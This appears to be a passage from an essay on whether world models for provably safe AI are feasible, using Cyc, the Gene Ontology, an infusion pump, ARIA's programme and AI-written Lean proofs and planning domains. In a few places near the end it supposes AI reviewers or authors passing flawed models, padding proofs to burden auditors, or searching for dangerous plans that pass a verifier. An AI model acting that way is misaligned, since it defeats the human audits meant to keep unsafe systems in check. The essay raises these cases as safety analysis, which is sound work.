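The original model also leaves out air traffic controllers. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, because an older avoidance system and a controller gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes pilots obey the system doesn't cover that accident, so even a model of two aircraft in an empty sky can be too narrow.

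### The Gene Ontology

Biologists maintain a much larger single-subject ontology called the Gene Ontology. It consists of a vocabulary for what genes do and annotations that link particular genes to those terms. A researcher who finds 200 unusually active genes in a tumour can use it to check whether many of them help cells divide.

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) reports 38,560 terms and 8,883,119 annotations, covering 5,557 species. The number of annotations is almost a third of the number of assertions in Cyc, so a narrow subject doesn't guarantee a small knowledge base. But programs infer many of the annotations from related genes, so the total overstates how much people wrote.

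A narrow subject also doesn't mean that the work ever ends. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aspromonte, Nugnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three years contributors revised large areas of the ontology, including cell metabolism and interactions between hosts and pathogens, and greatly increased the number of causal models of biological pathways, to more than 1,500.

Many research groups share this work. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Annotation contributors* lists the groups and their members, and the group for the plant *Arabidopsis* has three members. The International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* describes an editor at FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes, who finds errors in the Gene Ontology's metabolic terms and annotations, which spread to dozens of other resources. The editor is also setting up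 a subscription scheme because FlyBase's UK site lost its US federal funding.

Unlike Cyc, the Gene Ontology has outsiders who use it, correct it and add to it. Its narrow subject helps, because biologists can settle many disputes by looking at experiments. But its success is probably due to its open licence as well as its scope. A safety model would also need to be more reliable, because a wrong axiom may let a verifier approve a dangerous plan, whereas a wrong annotation in the Gene Ontology may waste a biologist's time.

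### What the Cleveland Clinic system drew on

Cyc's best-documented application suggests the opposite. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers’ Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that answered questions about heart patients at the Cleveland Clinic. One doctor wanted to know whether surgeons had ever put in a certain aortic valve backwards to replace a mitral valve, and how often infection followed. Such questions had usually taken one to ten weeks to answer, because one specialist had to clarify the question and another had to write the database query. With the system, most took 5 to 50 minutes.

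The program picked out medical terms in the question and offered the doctor short English phrases that might express parts of it. The doctor chose the right ones, and Cyc combined them into a formal query. To do this, it had to determine which phrases referred to the same thing. It distinguished a valve from the operation to implant it by using a rule that Cyc's staff had recorded in the 1980s, that no event is a physical object. It also used the fact that patients don't operate on themselves.

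The subject was narrow, and Cycorp and the clinic had to enlarge Cyc by only about 2 percent. Some additions were highly specific, such as the rule that the left atrium of the heart counts as enlarged if it is more than 3.8 centimetres across in a woman or 4.2 in a man. But when Lenat and colleagues measured what the system used, they were surprised to find that each question drew on hundreds of assertions that Cyc had contained before the project began. That fits Lenat's later figure of about 95 percent reuse.

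If he was right about what this meant, a narrow task needs broad knowledge, and safety researchers can't avoid Lenat's problem by choosing a small subject. But the figure comes from the system's builder, and there are several reasons to doubt that it supports that conclusion.

Cyc may have used more assertions than the task required. Nobody reported running the system without the older assertions, or building a second system from scratch. In Project Halo, teams with far smaller knowledge bases did at least as well as Cycorp on chemistry. Lenat and colleagues argued that picking out the useful assertions in advance and rewriting them for each application would be difficult and expensive. They may be right, but they didn't report how many different assertions the questions used in total. If a thousand questions kept drawing on the same 3,000, a hospital could have a small team write those.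 Lenat's case would be much stronger if each new question needed assertions that no earlier one had used.

Much of the older knowledge also served to interpret English. The infusion-pump model doesn't need knowledge to keep a program from confusing the patient's weight with the drug's concentration, because the engineers separated the two when they chose the variables. They used common sense to do that, and they need more of it to decide what the model can leave out, such as the colour of the bag. A narrow model can therefore omit much of Cyc's knowledge, but engineers still need that knowledge to build the model.

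### How far a safety model has to reach

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) wants to enclose neural networks in a guardrail, a program that can veto their outputs and that engineers understand well enough to prove things about. The guardrail would need a world model to predict the effects of those outputs. Worden argues that this model must include the human social world, not just the physical one, because AI systems also affect people's minds and institutions.

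Worden's main example is a chatbot. People tend to believe that anything that can hold a conversation has thoughts and feelings. A guardrail would therefore have to predict how a user will interpret the chatbot's replies, and notice if the user is in a dangerous state of mind. Worden acknowledges that a program would often have little evidence for such judgements, and that people are also unreliable at judging what others think and feel.

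Worden also argues that the science isn't ready. Physicists know roughly where their theories apply (Newton's laws, for example, work at speeds far below that of light). Their theories explain a great deal of data with few assumptions, and most make predictions. He thinks theories of human society fall short in all these respects, and calls a model that includes them "a daunting research challenge". Some of his claims about language models are out of date, such as that they can't finish a legal game of chess, but this argument doesn't depend on those claims.

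Another of Worden's examples suggests when a narrow model is enough. A steam locomotive is complicated, but because it runs on rails, its engineers don't have to prove that it is safe on streets, fields or beaches. The pump's tube limits the neural network in a similar way, because the network can affect the patient only by changing the flow. ACAS X acts through a person, but it can give a trained pilot only a small set of commands.

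Whether a narrow model is adequate depends heavily on how many ways the system can affect the world. A chatbot has no narrow limits on its effects, since it can say anything to anyone. Engineers can also remove a system's limits without noticing. If they let the pump's network send messages to the nurse, for example, it could suggest connecting a second pump. The original proof about the flow through the first tube would then no longer cover everything the network can do to the patient.

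### The price of allowing for everything

One answer to Worden within guaranteed-safe AI is to treat people as nondeterministic. The verifier must then prove that the system is safe whatever people do, which requires no theory of psychology. Worden suggests something similar when he says that a model's predictions can be modest, although the guardrail may then have to block more actions.

The pump shows how expensive this can be. Suppose that for some drug the limit is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour, and that the engineers don't trust anyone to enter the weight correctly. They assume only that the patient weighs between 0.5 and 200 kilograms, which covers everyone from a very premature baby to a very heavy adult. A dose of D milligrams an hour is provably safe only if it is within the limit for every weight in that range:

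D ≤ 2 × 0.5 = 1

The pump may therefore deliver only 1 milligram an hour, although an adult of 80 kilograms could safely have 160. The proof is sound, but the pump is useless as a painkiller until someone adds an empirical fact that narrows the range:

| What the model assumes about the patient's weight | Highest provably safe dose per hour |
|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 200 kg | 1 mg |
| At least 40 kg, because the ward treats only adults | 80 mg |
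| Within 5 percent of a scale reading of 80 kg | 152 mg |
| Exactly 80 kg | 160 mg |

Each stronger assumption permits a larger dose but could also be false. If the adult ward admits a severely underweight patient of 30 kilograms, the limit is 60 milligrams an hour, but the second row of the table permits 80.

So far the specification counts only overdoses as harm. Suppose it also requires enough of the drug to relieve pain, say at least 1 milligram per kilogram per hour. If the weight can lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, the dose must satisfy

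1 × maximum weight ≤ D ≤ 2 × minimum weight

A suitable dose exists only if the patient's maximum possible weight is no more than twice the minimum. In the range from 0.5 to 200 kilograms, the maximum is 400 times the minimum, so no dose can meet the specification. The scale narrows the range to between 76 and 84 kilograms, and any dose from 84 to 152 milligrams will do. Over-approximation lets engineers use a range instead of an exact value, but the range must be narrow enough, and only a measurement can make it so.

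ACAS X shows that this can work for human behaviour too. Jeannin and colleagues could limit what the pilot might do because earlier research had produced figures for how quickly and sharply pilots respond. They also tested looser limits. For the slowest pilots they considered, they raised the acceleration allowed before the pilot obeyed the advice from almost zero to half that of gravity. The number of situations in which no available advice was provably safe, even with a later correction, rose by about a fifth, from 11.6 billion to 14.2 billion, which seems tolerable. If the model had let pilots ignore the advice altogether, the advice could have made no difference to the proof.

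Nobody has comparable figures for how people respond to a chatbot. If the model allows that a user might do something terrible after reading any message, no reply is provably safe, and the guardrail must block every reply. Engineers who treat people as nondeterministic don't have to predict what a user will do, but to permit some replies they still need evidence of what a message won't make a user do. That evidence would have to come from the sciences that Worden considers unready.

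They also have to notice when the evidence stops applying. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. If visibility falls below what the engineers assumed, the car has to detect the change and work out what it means for safety. The pump would likewise need to recognise that someone has moved it to the children's ward, where the assumption that patients weigh at least 40 kilograms is false.

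### ARIA's change of focus

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, develop AI to help experts write the models, and test all of this on real systems. It has since changed its plans for the AI development and the real-world applications.

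ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to do the machine-learning work. In November 2025, davidad told ARIA that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. The agency cancelled that part and moved the money into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. It also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the new direction as applying formal methods to cybersecurity, and the programme's managers expected the first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. Ammann's programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

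The agency explained this by saying that AI had advanced faster than expected and that cyberattacks had become a more urgent danger. Ammann also wrote in the May 2026 thesis that governments were less likely to agree in time on requiring verified gatekeepers. None of these reasons concerns whether a world model of a hospital or a power grid is feasible, so they aren't an admission that people can't model the physical world well enough.

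Still, cybersecurity is a favourable place to start. People designed the processor that a program runs on and wrote down what each instruction should do. Much of the world model therefore already exists. Formal methods have also worked there before: Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Success with firewalls would show that proofs can cover more software at lower cost. It would be much weaker evidence about models of patients and nurses, whose behaviour nobody designed.

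Ammann is still interested in broader uses. The thesis lists robots working around people, hospital triage and vaccine supply chains among possible applications. It also calls for a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which engineers could combine differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model. The framework would allow for nondeterministic behaviour and for uncertainty that can't be assigned a probability. In this respect ARIA is as ambitious as the builders of upper ontologies, but it wants applications to share the mathematics while each supplies its own content.

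For models of climate, ecosystems and the economy, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency rather than correctness. That would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be false, so verifying consistency wouldn't support a guarantee of safety.

One of the programme's earlier projects comes closer to testing a model that includes people and organisations. A team led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The team is now working with companies to test AI systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

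## Whether AI authorship changes the outcome

Cyc could grow only as fast as its staff could write. AI systems now write formal text so quickly that a group starting today might produce as much as Cyc's staff did in a few weeks of work. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where in 2026 two companies had AI agents write very long proofs in a form a computer can check.

### Two very long proofs

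Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a multi-year project to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of agents running Claude formalized the proof in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August. According to Anthropic, the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the finished proof uses 29,500. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about what to do next.

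The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Peng moved them to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and their dependencies. It also stored statements separately from proofs, so an agent that needed a theorem only had to know its statement. Cycorp had found that larger teams tended to produce less in total because their work became less coherent. A map like this may let many more authors work at once.

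The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The proof that mathematicians' list of these groups is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

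The work also exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and forgotten assumptions, but 34 were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and had to use a different argument.

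The agents wrote more lines of Lean in 24 days than Cyc's staff wrote assertions in four decades, although a line of Lean isn't equivalent to a Cyc assertion. Writing speed no longer limits what people can formalise, at least in mathematics.

### What Lean can't check

When an agent writes an invalid step in Lean, it gets an error message and can try again without anyone's help, thousands of times if necessary. It gets no such message when it writes a false axiom about the infusion pump. If it writes that the motor never runs more than 5 percent too fast, someone has to run the motor to check.

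The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and the agents derived everything else. Nobody can derive most of the statements in a world model this way, so Lean could check only a small part of one written by agents.

Even in mathematics, people have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It refers to the natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

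Anthropic avoided this problem because Lean's main library, which experts check carefully, already contained a statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that the agents had proved that statement. Axiom had no such reference, and the statement of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of them describe 26 exceptional groups, most of which aren't in the library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's agents had proved it.

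This is good evidence because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. If the agents had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, for example, the real group would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete.

For a safety model, a successful proof is much weaker evidence, because false axioms often make safety easier to prove. For example, typing 0.5 instead of 1.05 in the motor axiom more than doubles the highest command that can be proved safe. If developers reward an AI author for models whose safety proofs succeed, they may encourage this kind of mistake.

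The people who rely on a proof also have to check that it covers the right claim. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

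### AI-written planning models

Researchers have tested more directly whether language models can write world models. Many of the tests use planning domains, which list the actions available in a setting and each action's preconditions and effects. In a planning domain for the hospital ward, starting an infusion might have two preconditions, a connected tube and a bag containing the prescribed drug, and one effect, that the drug flows.

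*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models short descriptions of 101 domains. The descriptions named the actions and supplied the vocabulary, but the models had to work out the preconditions and effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 58 percent for preconditions and 59 percent for effects, on a measure that counted both missing and superfluous items. With three chances to correct its syntax, it reached 65 and 67 percent. Domains that wouldn't run apparently scored zero, so some of the shortfall came from faulty syntax rather than faulty knowledge. But when Hu and colleagues examined one model's errors by hand, they found that most came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. Cyc's staff also tended to leave out premises that people take for granted.

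Newer models do better, especially with help. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested two inexpensive models on ten domains. Their full method first gives the model information about word meanings from two language databases. Programs and AI reviewers then check each action. Finally, planning programs try to solve a practice problem, and if they fail, AI agents debate what to change. The figures below are the share of new problems a planner could solve using the finished domain.

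| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53% | 71% |
| Several attempts, with error messages from planners | 66% | 77% |
| Reasoning step by step before writing | 86% | 84% |
| Full method | 95% | 93% |
| Full method, hardest domain only | 47% | 33% |

The hardest domain, Barman, is about a robot that mixes cocktails. It has 109 preconditions and effects, compared with 14 for the simplest. None of the other methods that Liu and colleagues tried solved any Barman problems.

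These scores measure whether a planner can find a plan, not whether the model is true. A missing precondition usually makes plans easier to find. If the ward's domain leaves out the requirement that the bag contain the prescribed drug, a planner can still produce a plan for starting the infusion, but that plan might use the wrong bag. The full method stops revising a domain as soon as one planner solves the practice problem, so it could easily leave this error in place.

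Liu and colleagues also compared the finished domains with the human-written originals. On average, the AI-written versions contained 97 to 99 percent of the original preconditions and effects, but the comparison didn't count wrong statements that the AI had added. GPT-5-mini's version of Barman contained over 90 percent of the original preconditions and effects, yet planners could solve only a third of the problems with it. When the parts of a model depend heavily on each other, a few mistakes can keep planners from solving most problems.

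The language models may also have seen these domains before, since all ten come from a well-known planning competition. Hu and colleagues found signs that a language model had memorised much of the material in some earlier tests, but little of the material in their own. A hospital that wants a model of its own wards can't count on a language model having seen that domain before.

The hospital would also have no correct original to compare the result with. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, with feedback from symbolic tools, produced a correct version of every test domain at least once. The hospital would have to know which attempt was correct to benefit from this. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) relied on human experts to judge simplified versions of planning domains, because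 a domain can have more than one correct simplification and the judgement would be hard to automate.

### Models written as programs

Language models can also write a world model as ordinary code that simulates an environment. *ProDVI* (2026) describes two early systems from 2024. In Code World Models, a language model writes a Python program and repairs it when the program fails tests or doesn't match recorded events. WorldCoder improves its program by acting in the environment.

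According to *PoE-World* (2025), systems like WorldCoder have trouble beyond simple grid worlds because they search for one large program that describes everything. PoE-World instead combines the predictions of many small programs. After a brief demonstration, it could build models good enough for planning in complex Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. An auditor would find each small program easier to read than one large one, but would still have to work out how the programs behave together.

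Later work has taken on harder environments. *Mind-Studio* (2026) generates models of games in which the player can't see everything and must deal with hidden boundaries and obstacles that behave randomly. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can write formal models of real software in which many processes run at once. The AI must work out what each function does and state what counts as correct behavior for the software.

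Games and software suit this approach because developers can run them as often as they like and compare the results with the model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect, replay and verify a world model written as code, but authors have to build one for each environment. These systems are therefore closer to the pump model than to Cyc. They are evidence that AI can write narrow models, but we can infer little from them about whether it could write a general one.

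*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) identifies a limit on learning from data that matters for safety. A language model proposes the form of a law, and the paper's system then estimates the numbers in it from recorded data. Adjusting those numbers "cannot restore a mechanism the program never contained". With enough measurements, engineers could correct 0.5 to 1.05 in the axiom about the pump's motor. But if no tube kinked during the measurements, nothing in the data would prompt the AI to add a kinked tube to the model.

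### AI-drafted ontologies

AI-drafted ontologies show a similar pattern. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 118 questions that an ontology should be able to answer, on subjects such as wine, wildlife and video games. One question was "Which plants eat animals?" A model can easily find *plant*, *animal* and *eats* because the words are in the question. But to answer it, the ontology also needs the class *carnivorous plant* and two axioms, one that every carnivorous plant is a plant and one that each eats some animal.

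The models recovered the explicit terms more reliably than they built the ontologies, and they had particular difficulty with properties, hierarchies and axioms. A verifier can prove nothing without the axioms, though the familiar vocabulary might reassure a person who skims the draft.

Li and colleagues also had trouble agreeing on the correct answers. One annotator drafted each answer and two experts reviewed it. The experts accepted 101 of the 118 drafts and revised the other 17, ten of which came from the most complicated ontology.

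### How long an audit would take

If AI can write the model, people's main task becomes checking it, as in the knowledge resource that Chaudhri and colleagues propose. AI systems could help by suggesting alternatives when a statement fails a check.

Reading a model of Cyc's size, at one minute for each of 30 million assertions, would take

30,000,000 minutes / 60 / 2,000 hours a year = 250 person-years

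AI authorship would save labour only if people could audit each statement quickly. At one minute per statement, the audit would take 250 person-years, an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc. But a minute is often too little to find out whether a simple statement is true, even if it is enough to understand it. At ten minutes each, the audit would take 2,500 person-years, more than Cyc itself took.

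Reading everything once also wouldn't find every mistake. If the model had 5 serious errors per 1,000 assertions, as in the defective version of SUMO that Álvez and colleagues repaired, it would contain 150,000 such errors. Auditors who caught 80 percent of them would leave 30,000. A second, equally good group that missed errors independently of the first would reduce this to 6,000, but would take another 250 person-years.

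Mathematicians don't have to read all of Axiom's 43.1 million lines, because Lean has already checked the proofs. They need to read only the 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take one person two or three weeks at a minute per line. Reading everything would take about 360 person-years. In a world model, a far larger share of the text is like those definitions.

### Ways to read less

A program can test a model's predictions against millions of records overnight. This works well for common events, such as ordinary variations in a motor's speed, but poorly for rare accidents. If an axiom fails once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one failure. The records would also have to include whatever went wrong.

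Dalrymple and colleagues propose testing Level 2 models against scientists' own theories. This would catch a system that ignores known pharmacology, but not a mistake that the scientists share.

**AI reviewers.** Other AI systems could read every assertion and pass on only the doubtful ones. In an early test in 2025, Hu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find errors in planning domains, and its judgements barely agreed with human annotators' (kappa 0.10). Today's models are far more capable, and Liu and colleagues found that their AI checks improved the finished domains. When they removed the stage in which planners test the domain and agents debate the failures, GPT-5-mini's score on Barman fell from 33 to 7 percent.

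Using several reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses one error in ten. If they err independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand, which leaves 150 of the 150,000 errors. But AI systems learn from much the same text, which seldom mentions what everyone takes for granted. If every AI reviewer overlooks the same 5 percent of the errors, at least 7,500 will remain however many reviewers the developers add. An AI reviewer could also let errors through to get a flawed model approved.

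Developers can measure some of this with planted errors, which should include plenty of omissions because AI authors are prone to leave things out.

Auditors could check a random sample of the assertions. They could read 3,000 in 50 hours, and finding no errors would suggest that fewer than one in a thousand assertions is wrong. But a model of 30 million assertions could still contain almost 30,000 errors, and a single error may be enough for an AI system searching for a dangerous plan to find one that passes the verifier.

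Sampling therefore works well for rejecting bad models, but it is a poor basis for approving a model for use with a capable and possibly hostile system. It also wouldn't meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Level 3, which requires human experts to audit the whole model.

Reading only the axioms a proof uses seems the most promising option. Auditors can ignore any axiom that the proof's certificate doesn't list. If the certificate lists 400 axioms, they can read them in less than seven hours. They could also spend a full working day on each one, running tests and consulting specialists, and finish in less than two person-years.

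The auditors would also have to read the definitions behind those axioms. A hostile author could make this harder by choosing a proof that uses thousands of axioms when a few hundred would do. Since AI systems are good at finding proofs, developers could have other systems look for a shorter list of axioms and send the auditors only that list.

AI could shorten the list further by deriving some of the assumptions from others, which would make the model more like Mizar. Engineers would then check a few measurements for the pump's motor instead of a separate axiom for every operating condition.

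### Who chose the symbols?

People who write a model by hand know what each of its symbols stands for, which solves half of the ontology identification problem. When an AI system writes the model, people have to read it to learn what the symbols stand for.

That is still much easier than interpreting a neural network, because the text will contain a variable called *weight*, probably with a comment explaining it. But a familiar name may not have the expected meaning. Liu and colleagues give examples of AI-written domains in which two symbols, *tile-clear* and *tile-free*, meant the same thing, and in which the AI had swapped the start and destination of a walk.

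The opposite mistake, giving one symbol two meanings, could be dangerous. Suppose an AI system drafts the pump model from several pharmacology papers. Some give doses per kilogram of total body weight and others per kilogram of lean body weight, but the draft calls both *weight*. If the safe limit is 0.1 milligrams an hour per kilogram of lean weight, a patient who weighs 100 kilograms, of which 60 are lean, should receive at most 6 milligrams an hour. If the pump uses the patient's weight from the scale, it may deliver 10, even though every axiom looks reasonable and the proof is valid.

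Human authors make such mistakes too. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem uses a symbol that every mathematician knows, but not all of them would remember that it includes zero in Lean. But engineers who wrote the pump model could say which weight they had meant. An AI system could also answer, but people would have to check that its answer fits the way the axioms use the symbol. They could, for example, read the definitions, predict what the model implies for some new patients, and compare their predictions with the model's results. If the two often differ, the readers haven't understood the symbols.

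The safest arrangement may be for people to write the vocabulary and AI systems to write the axioms. For example, engineers would define w as total body weight, state how a nurse should measure it, and forbid any other use of the symbol. Hu and colleagues tested something similar by supplying the vocabulary in their descriptions and leaving the models to work out how each action used it. A vocabulary of a few hundred terms is small enough for people to write and discuss, and they would decide what the terms mean even if AI systems wrote all the axioms.

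An AI author may need a concept that people haven't supplied, such as a new measure of how quickly a patient's body clears the drug. If it can define the concept using the existing vocabulary, people can read the definition. Otherwise, they have to work out what the new symbol corresponds to in the patient, as they would with a variable inside a neural network.
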